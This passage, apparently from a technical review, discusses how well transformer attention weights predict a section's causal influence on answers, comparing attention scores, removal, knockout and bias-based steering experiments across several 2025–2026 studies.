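The paper's own score, RIFT, uses the same graph as attention rollout, but finds the single best route from a token to the answer instead of adding up all the routes. Each step in a route has a resistance of 1 divided by its weight, and the score is 1 divided by the route's total resistance. In the earlier two-layer example, the document token's best route goes through the question token, with weights of 0.4 and 0.4. Its resistance is 1/0.4 + 1/0.4 = 5, so its score is 0.2. The question token's best route has a resistance of 1/0.6 + 1/0.4 = 4.17, so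 its score is 0.24.

The table shows the mean Spearman correlation with the effects of replacement, for the models' correct answers to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. All values except RIFT's come from the reported differences, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Widest path (the route whose weakest step is strongest) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
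| Strongest attention weight from the answer position in any layer | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Nearness to the answer | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Across Jin and colleagues' nine datasets, most of them synthetic, RIFT's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Their closest score to RAPT averages the attention from the answer position over layers. That score did significantly worse than RIFT on eight of the nine datasets.

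Methods that combine many routes do badly because early tokens have far more routes to the answer position. In a model with 28 layers, 28 routes lead there from the previous token, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Attention flow, one of these methods, ranked the words from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts.

The strongest single weight does surprisingly well for such a simple measure, probably largely because it finds the word that contains the answer. Marking only that word and its matching words in the question gives correlations of 0.61 and 0.60. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation was about 0.43.

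The study is evidence that attention can locate the word a model is about to copy, but it is weaker evidence about sections. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the answers were single tokens. Each RIFT score also applies to only one token, and adding up the scores of 700 document tokens would not give a share of anything.

### When the largest weight has a small effect

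Two studies from June 2026 find clear mismatches between weights and effects, though neither measures attention to sections of a prompt.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) studies a 0.6-billion-parameter model that uses softmax weights to choose between the outputs of earlier layers. An ordinary transformer adds these outputs with equal weight. Javadov removed one group of outputs at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell on 200 synthetic lookup questions.

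| Group of outputs | Weight, attention parts | Fall | Weight, feedforward parts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial token vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block of layers | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In both parts of the model, the group with the largest weight doesn't have the largest effect. In the feedforward parts, the initial token vectors have less than half the weight of the current block but five times its effect. The most recent finished block gets 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight but has no detectable effect.

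Javadov calls this a sharp dissociation, which is fair for the sizes, but the order agrees more closely. In each part of the model, only the top two groups swap places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. This isn't strong evidence in either direction, because the study covers only four groups and one small model, which answers just 54% of the questions correctly. The weights are also over layers, not tokens. The study is relevant to RAPT as a warning that softmax shares can be wrong about size even when they are nearly right about order.

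Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. The input for each curve is a sequence of 128 numbers. To find which positions matter, Konda ran the model on a curve from one class, copied the model's internal vector at one position into the run for a curve from the other class, and measured how far the output moved towards the first class.

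In the head that Konda examined, position 11 got the most attention, with a weight of 0.101, but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Position 31 had the largest effect, with a weight of less than 0.01. Position 13 was second on both measures.

Attention was a better guide to groups of positions. Prime-numbered positions got more attention than the others, which makes sense mathematically because their values determine all the rest. Seven of the ten most influential positions were prime, although only 31 of the 128 positions are. Attention was higher on the right group even though it was a poor guide to the influence of individual positions within it, which fits the argument that section totals are safer than rankings of single tokens. But the model has about 500,000 parameters and doesn't process language, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in language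 models.

### What removal gets wrong

All of these studies use the effect of an intervention as the ground truth for judging attention. But removal also has flaws, and these cause some of the disagreements with attention.

As Bastings and Filippova point out, removing a section may change the answer only because the shortened text is unlike normal text. Replacing the section with filler of the same length and style reduces this problem but adds noise, because the result depends on the choice of filler. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same words twice with different random words, the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. One replacement per section is therefore not enough, and attention can't be expected to predict the effect of a single replacement much better than another replacement does.

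More seriously, removal misses redundant sections. If the instructions and the document both give the meeting date, deleting either one might raise the loss by 0.1 nats, and deleting both might raise it by 4. Testing the sections one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Testing random subsets of the sections helps, because some subsets leave out both.

The duplicate can also be in the model itself. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a software manual that supports an answer the model learned in training, so removing the manual changes little. They compared how four attribution methods, all based on changing the context, ranked passages before and after a model learned the same knowledge in training. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.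 The top-k drop and the LDS can't reveal this problem, since they also rely on removal.

Trinh and colleagues measure whether a passage is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. If accuracy is 40% with no context and 90% with all of it, the context adds 50 points. A passage that raises accuracy to 85% by itself supplies 45 of those points, so its sufficiency is 0.9. If removing the passage lowers accuracy only to 88%, 2 of the 50 points are lost, so its necessity is 0.04. High sufficiency with low necessity means something else in the context supplies the same information. This test wouldn't detect knowledge the model already had, because accuracy would then be high with no context.

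Comparisons between methods also go wrong when the methods remove different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and measures how well the output is preserved, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more words. On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80 depending on the method. Random scores kept 80 words and beat six of the seven real methods, including attention.

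Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same fraction of words on average. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average on this test. Attention from the last layer scored 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. On the opposite test, which removes the words with high scores, attention was no better than random in one model (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better in the other (0.507 against 0.499). In this study, attention seems to be better at identifying words that help preserve the output than words that are necessary for it.

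The effects of deleting two sections are hard to compare when the sections differ in length. Deleting the document removes 700 tokens, while deleting the question removes 100. Dividing each effect by length only partly corrects for this, since the first 100 tokens removed may matter more than the next 100. It is fairer to compare the effect of deleting the question with the spread of effects from deleting several random 100-token stretches of the document, one at a time.

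Removing text from a prompt also changes where the model attends in the remaining text. Huang and Chan suggest a second version of the test that fixes the attention weights at their original values and changes only the content of the perturbed words. This version is closer to what an attention figure measures. The ordinary version better predicts what would happen if a user left the text out.

### Deleting a section or blocking attention to it

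Deleting a section tests whether the answer depends on it by any route. Knockout can test a particular route, such as direct attention from the last position to the document. It sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits Geva and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023.

Blocking every position after the document from attending to it, in every layer and head, prevents any of its content from reaching the answer. AT2's removals work this way. The effect is nearly the same as deleting the document. The main difference is that deleting its 700 tokens moves the question 700 positions closer to the instructions, while blocking leaves every token in place.

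If only the last position is blocked from attending to the document, the document's content can still reach it through the question's tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same effect in vision-language models. When the researchers blocked the final token's attention to the question, the punctuation and template tokens in between could still attend to the question and pass its content on. Blocking only the last position therefore measures what direct attention adds to the information that arrives indirectly.

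Indirect routes can form in early layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that the other tokens in the context needed to attend to a name in only one or two layers to pick up what the model later needed to copy it. Without that attention, models often referred to the right entity in different words. A knockout that begins halfway through the model may therefore be too late to block these routes.

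These intermediate readings can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), blocking attention from the answer options to the passage before them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of reading questions from 77.65% to 51.95%.

Blocking a section also increases the remaining attention weights, because they still have to sum to 1. If a head gives the section 0.20 of its attention, blocking it raises every other weight by 25%. If the head gives it 0.90, every other weight becomes ten times as large, and the output may change because the other tokens are amplified. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) distinguishes blocking from deleting only the section's contribution, which keeps all the weights as they were and subtracts the section's weighted value vectors from the head's output.

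Attention sinks make the side effect worse. Blocking all of the instructions in the example, including the first token, removes 0.50 of the attention and doubles the other weights. Blocking all of them except the first token removes only 0.10 and raises the other weights by 11%. *How Language Models Process Negation* uses a variant that keeps the first token visible for a similar reason, so that the model still works fairly normally. Blocking an equal number of other tokens, as Lin and colleagues did, is a useful control whether or not the first token is blocked.

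Running both tests is often worthwhile. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) deletes an empty "thinking" block from the prompt, separately blocks the response's attention to it, and evaluates both with the same measure. It also blocks attention in only the 5% or 1% of heads that attend most to the thinking block. Because it chooses these heads by attention alone, this is a fair test of whether high attention identifies the heads that affect the outcome.

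Suppose the answer's log-probability falls by 3.5 nats when the example document is deleted, but by only 0.6 when the last prompt position and the answer are blocked from attending to it. Most of the document's influence must then have come through the tokens of the question or the template, and the document's attention share at the last position would understate how much the answer depended on it.

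In the table, "high" and "low" describe a section's sink-corrected share relative to the other sections. "Blocking" means preventing only direct attention to the section from the last prompt position and the answer. Each reading is the most likely one if the pattern holds over many prompts.

| Attention | Deletion | Blocking | What the pattern suggests | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large effect | Large effect | The model read the section directly and the answer depended on it | Replace the content and see whether the answer follows |
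| High | Large effect | Small effect | The answer depended on the section, but its content arrived through other tokens | Block the tokens in between as well |
| High | Small effect | Small effect | The section is redundant, the model already knew its content, or the attention had no use | Keep only this section; change its facts |
| Low | Large effect | Large effect | A few heads or a short passage did the work, and averaging hid them | Split the section; look at heads separately |
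| Low | Large effect | Small effect | Other tokens passed the content on, or the gap in the prompt disturbed the model | Replace the section with filler |
| Low | Small effect | Small effect | The answer probably didn't depend on the section, unless something else supplies the same content | Remove it together with other sections |
| High or low | Small effect | Large effect | The knockout itself disturbed the model | Block an equal number of other tokens |

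## Testing a reading by changing the attention

People who blame a wrong answer on a low RAPT usually mean that the model would have answered differently if it had given the same content more attention. Testing this requires changing the attention weights while leaving all the text in place, since deleting a section only shows whether the answer depends on its content. Attention knockout, the extreme case, sets the weights on a section to zero, but smaller changes are closer to the differences that RAPT studies report.

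### Adding a bias to the scores

The usual method adds a constant b to the score of every token in the section just before softmax. This multiplies the section's terms in the softmax by e^b and leaves the others as they were. If the section had a share A of the head's attention, its new share is

**A·e^b / (A·e^b + 1 − A)**

For A = 0.245 and b = 0.5, e^b is about 1.65 and A·e^b is 0.404. The section's share of attention rises from 0.245 to 0.404/(0.404 + 0.755), or 0.35. Its RAPT rises by the same factor, 1.42, because the token counts haven't changed. The relative amounts of attention on tokens inside the section stay the same, as do those on tokens outside it.

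The formula is exact for one head whose scores are otherwise unchanged, but it gives only an upper limit for an average over heads. Suppose one head gives the section almost none of its attention and another gives it 0.49, so the mean is again 0.245. A bias of 0.5 leaves the first head near zero and raises the second to 0.61, so the mean rises to 0.31 instead of the 0.35 the formula predicts. Scores in later layers also change, since they depend on what earlier layers add to the residual stream. Experimenters therefore need to measure the attention again after adding the bias.

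Some researchers multiply the weights after softmax and rescale them to sum to 1. Doubling a section's weights this way is the same as adding a bias of ln 2, or about 0.69, to its scores before softmax.

### More attention to images in an untrained model

Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with reinforcement learning on games and navigation. Afterwards it scored up to about 11 percentage points higher on simple questions about the images, and the RAPT of the image tokens had risen slightly. To test whether the extra attention could have contributed to the improvement, they took the model as it was before this training and added a bias to the image tokens in the later half of its 36 layers.

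The questions were about the number of holes in a map (FrozenLake), the value of a circled card (EzPoints), the number of boxes in a puzzle (Sokoban) or the object straight ahead (Navigation). The researchers used cross-validation to choose the strength of the bias from a list of values between 0 and 5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change in the number of right answers in brackets.

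| Where the bias was added | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.89 | 82.22 | 25.00 | 78.75 |
| Image tokens, later layers | 33.89 (+9) | 83.33 (+2) | 27.86 (+4) | 80.50 (+14) |
| Text tokens, later layers | 23.33 (−10) | 77.78 (−8) | 24.29 (−1) | 78.75 (0) |
| All prompt tokens, later layers | 30.56 (+3) | 81.67 (−1) | 26.43 (+2) | 78.88 (+1) |
| Image tokens, earlier layers | 31.67 (+5) | 81.67 (−1) | 26.43 (+2) | 79.00 (+2) |
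| Image tokens, all layers | 33.89 (+9) | 82.22 (0) | 26.43 (+2) | 80.63 (+15) |

The changes in brackets follow from the sizes of the test sets. Each test set was a fifth of its dataset, or 180 images for FrozenLake, 180 for EzPoints, 140 for Sokoban and 160 for Navigation. The Navigation figures don't fit 160 images, since 80.50% would be 128.8 correct answers, but they fit the full 800. They may therefore include images used to choose the bias.

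These numbers are small, and whether the 9 extra right answers in FrozenLake could be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 9 became right and none became wrong, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If 20 became right and 11 became wrong, it would do so about 15% of the time.

The text-token control is the best evidence that the direction of the change matters. In an input with only text and images, adding b to the text has the same effect as subtracting b from the images. If b was similar in size in both conditions, the results cover less, normal and more attention to the image. In FrozenLake, the model got 42, 52 and 61 answers right in that order, and accuracy did not fall in any environment as attention to the image rose. A bias that only disturbed the model would probably have lowered accuracy in both directions.

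Biasing all the prompt tokens is a check on noise. When the model predicts the first token of its answer, it can attend only to the prompt, and adding the same constant to every score leaves softmax unchanged. The bias can therefore affect only the later tokens. Most of the questions ask for a single number, so it should have little effect on the answers. The change of 3 answers in FrozenLake suggests that gains of 2 or 4 elsewhere are within the noise.

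The same approach had some success in other models. Zhang and colleagues trained the strength of the bias, with the rest of the model frozen, for Qwen3-VL-4B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The number of correct answers rose in all nine combinations of model and game, by 20 for Qwen3-VL-4B in FrozenLake and by 1 to 5 in the others.

### Whether so small a shift can explain the gain

The experiment supports the claim that more attention to the image can help. Whether this explains the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on how much training changed the attention. If the input contains only images and text, the RAPT figures imply that the image had about 72% of the tokens and that its share of the attention rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. The calculated token share is the same before and after training, which is consistent with that assumption.

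In a single head, a bias of about 0.07 would produce that change. The smallest non-zero bias on the researchers' list was 0.25, which would raise the share to 29.4%, a rise almost four times as large. If the RAPT figures average over all layers and training changed only the later half, the equivalent bias in those layers would be about 0.14, still well below 0.25.

If the gain of 5 points in FrozenLake came from a bias of 0.25, and the effect is proportional to the bias, a bias of 0.07 would add 1.4 points, or two or three answers out of 180. If the chosen bias was stronger than 0.25, the estimate would be lower. On these figures, the shift in total attention seems too small to account for most of the improvement from training.

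Adding the fixed bias to checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning raised FrozenLake accuracy by a further 3.9 to 7.8 points, about as much as it helped the model before this training. This suggests that the training did not help mainly by increasing attention to the image, because the bias should then have helped the trained checkpoints less.

Training also changed what the language model computed from the image. In FrozenLake, a probe on layer 17 of the language model identified the number of holes 80.56% of the time before training and 91.67% near the end. The accuracy of a probe on the image encoder stayed between 65.56% and 68.89%. Better internal vectors could improve the answers even if attention stayed the same.

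Training could still have moved attention from the ice to the holes, or changed a few heads a lot, while hardly changing the image's total share. A direct test of the total would give the untrained model a bias of 0.07 and the trained model a bias of −0.07. If the shift in total attention matters, the untrained model should gain some accuracy and the trained model should lose some.

An attention sink among the text tokens would complicate this. Suppose the first token takes 0.45 of the attention (an invented figure). The rest of the text then gets 0.305, which is 3.2 times as much attention per token as the image gets, compared with 7.9 times when the sink counts as text. If training reduced the sink from 0.45 to 0.42 and all the other weights kept their proportions, the image's share would rise from 24.5% to 25.8%. This would account for the whole observed shift without any change in how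 the model divides its attention between the image and the other text.

The text-token control has the same weakness. A bias on all the text also strengthens the sink, which can make heads contribute less to the output. Accuracy may have fallen for that reason, and repeating the control without biasing the first token would help test this.

### When changes in both directions hurt

Extra attention to images doesn't help every model. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, asked models to count objects on textured backgrounds. They doubled or halved the attention weights on the image tokens in every layer, which is the same as a bias of 0.69 or −0.69. The table gives the fraction of exact counts:

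| Attention to the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Doubled | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B, both changes lowered accuracy. Either the original balance was close to the best one for this task, or any change of that size disrupts the model. The results by layer favour the second explanation for the middle layers. When Sengupta and colleagues doubled the image weights in Qwen3-VL-8B's middle layers and held the image's share at 40% elsewhere, accuracy fell to 0.08. It stayed at 0.33 when they doubled the weights in the late layers instead.

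More selective changes worked slightly better. Doubling the attention weights on the objects and halving those on the background in only the late layers raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 0.35. A single figure for the whole image can't distinguish this change from one that shifts attention to the background.

### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya tried a similar intervention on text, with mostly null results. They studied function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which they thought might relay information from earlier text. If so, giving these tokens more attention should help a model use distant context. They added a bias of up to 2.0 to function tokens in every layer and head of four models. They then measured how much predictions worsened with distance, an outcome they defined loosely.

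At the strongest bias, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on behaviour were:

| Model | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement at any distance |
| OPT-1.3B | 2.82 points better at 15 tokens, 1.53 points worse at 40, about zero overall |
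| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.03 points worse, from only two random seeds |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their vectors hold, and that the amount of attention they receive is largely a by-product. In another of their experiments, which fits this explanation, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries reduced GPT-2's predicted probability of a word 80 tokens away only about a quarter as much as inserting random content words did. A new comma adds a position with its own vector, whereas the bias makes the model attend more to existing positions. The distinction isn't complete, because a bias in every layer also changes what the existing vectors hold.

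The null results are weaker than they look because the researchers checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They acknowledge that the bias may not have had the same effect at 40 to 90 tokens, where the null results matter most. Within one head, the bias multiplies the weight of every function token, near or far, by the same factor. But nearby and distant tokens get their attention from different heads, so the bias can change their average attention by different amounts.

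The measured rise is also surprisingly small. A bias of 2.0 multiplies a token's term in the softmax by 7.4, which would raise each function token's weight by about 150% in a head where function tokens had 30% of the attention. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the study's average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included tokens that received no bias. Until someone measures the shift by token type and distance, these results are only modest evidence that attention to function tokens doesn't matter.

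### Steering attention towards instructions

Developers also change attention to make models follow instructions. An early method, in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), steers attention towards text that the user has marked. It changes only some of the heads, and finding the right ones takes many test runs. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) avoids that search by steering every head.

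The SpotLight method sets a target for the marked text's share of attention. It adds a bias of ln(target/current share) only when the share in a head is below the target. If the target is 0.10 and the current share is 0.05, the bias is ln 2 and the new share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or 0.095, slightly under the target.

With a target of 0.10, SpotLight improved all seven models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction on 51% of the prompts, up from 42%, and the other models gained 5 to 11 percentage points. On HotpotQA, Venkateswaran and Contractor marked the supporting facts instead, and Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

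In a test of refusals, models refused more harmful requests as the target rose, but also more harmless ones. An extreme target made the output incoherent. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) describe a model that had to sound sad while defining art. With a SpotLight target of 0.2 it answered the question, but with 0.4 it only described its sadness. They found that adding the same constant bias in every head caused a much smaller loss of relevance.

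SpotLight sets a target for the marked text's share of attention, regardless of the text's length. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a share of 0.10 is a RAPT of 5 for 20 tokens of instructions and 0.5 for 200 tokens. A sink in the marked text can also raise the share above the target even when the other marked tokens get little attention. The instructions in the example prompt have a share of 0.50 with the first token and 0.10 without it. With a target of 0.20, SpotLight would add no bias to a head with those shares if the marked text included the first token, and a bias of ln 2 if it didn't.

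These gains are good evidence that steering works in practice, but weaker evidence about why it works. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of marking unimportant text to future work, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on marking the right words.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, provide a more informative control. Their method changes the marked tokens' keys instead of the scores, by strengthening directions associated with relevance in selected heads. In one task, CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one, and the model should prefer the new one. Another task asks the model to replace "he" and "she" with "they". The results for Qwen3-4B were:

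| Change to the marked tokens' keys | New fact preferred | Pronoun score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.00 | 90.52 |
| Learned directions, selected heads | 99.02 | 93.26 |
| Random directions, selected heads | 94.96 | 88.66 |
| Random directions, no head selection | 86.12 | 36.95 |

Random directions produced most of the gain on the first task, but they still strengthened part of the marked tokens' keys, so this doesn't show that marking random text would have worked. Without head selection, the method nearly doubled one score and ruined the other. Li and colleagues' results are a good reason to try any bias on a second, unrelated task, since an intervention can improve one score while badly disrupting the model.

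### Interpreting a positive or a null result

A positive result shows that changing the attention by this amount can change the answer. It doesn't show that too little attention caused the original error, since the bias may compensate for a different problem or change a wrong answer merely by disturbing the model. Three controls help rule out disturbance: reversing the sign of the bias, moving the same amount of attention to other tokens, and trying several strengths, including one that matches the difference in attention the claim is about.

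*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for a different intervention. Strengthening a direction that a probe had linked to an object's position corrected 3 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 11 errors, while strengthening random directions corrected none. An equivalent control for attention would bias several random sets of tokens until each gained as much attention as the section did.

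A null result is informative only if the attention actually moved at the positions that matter for the answer. Even then, the answer may stay wrong for other reasons. *InCue* (2026), which increases attention to the relevant part of an image, describes three kinds of failure:

- The object was so small that the image tokens had already lost the necessary detail.
- The model's general knowledge outweighed the image, for example when it assumed that a fire hydrant was red.
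- The right option gained on a confident wrong answer but didn't overtake it.

Measuring the change in the right answer's log-probability is better than counting right answers, because a count misses changes in probability that leave the model's answer the same. More attention can also strengthen the wrong answer. If the document says that the meeting has moved from 3 May to 10 May, increasing attention to that sentence makes both dates easier to copy.

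A model can also depend on a section even when the test gives a null result. Suppose a bias of 0.54 raises the example document's share of attention from 0.20 to 0.30 but changes the answer's log-probability by only 0.02 nats, while deleting the document lowers the log-probability by 3.5 nats. The answer depends heavily on the document, but a share of 0.20 is already enough. The document's low RAPT would then describe the attention accurately without indicating a problem.
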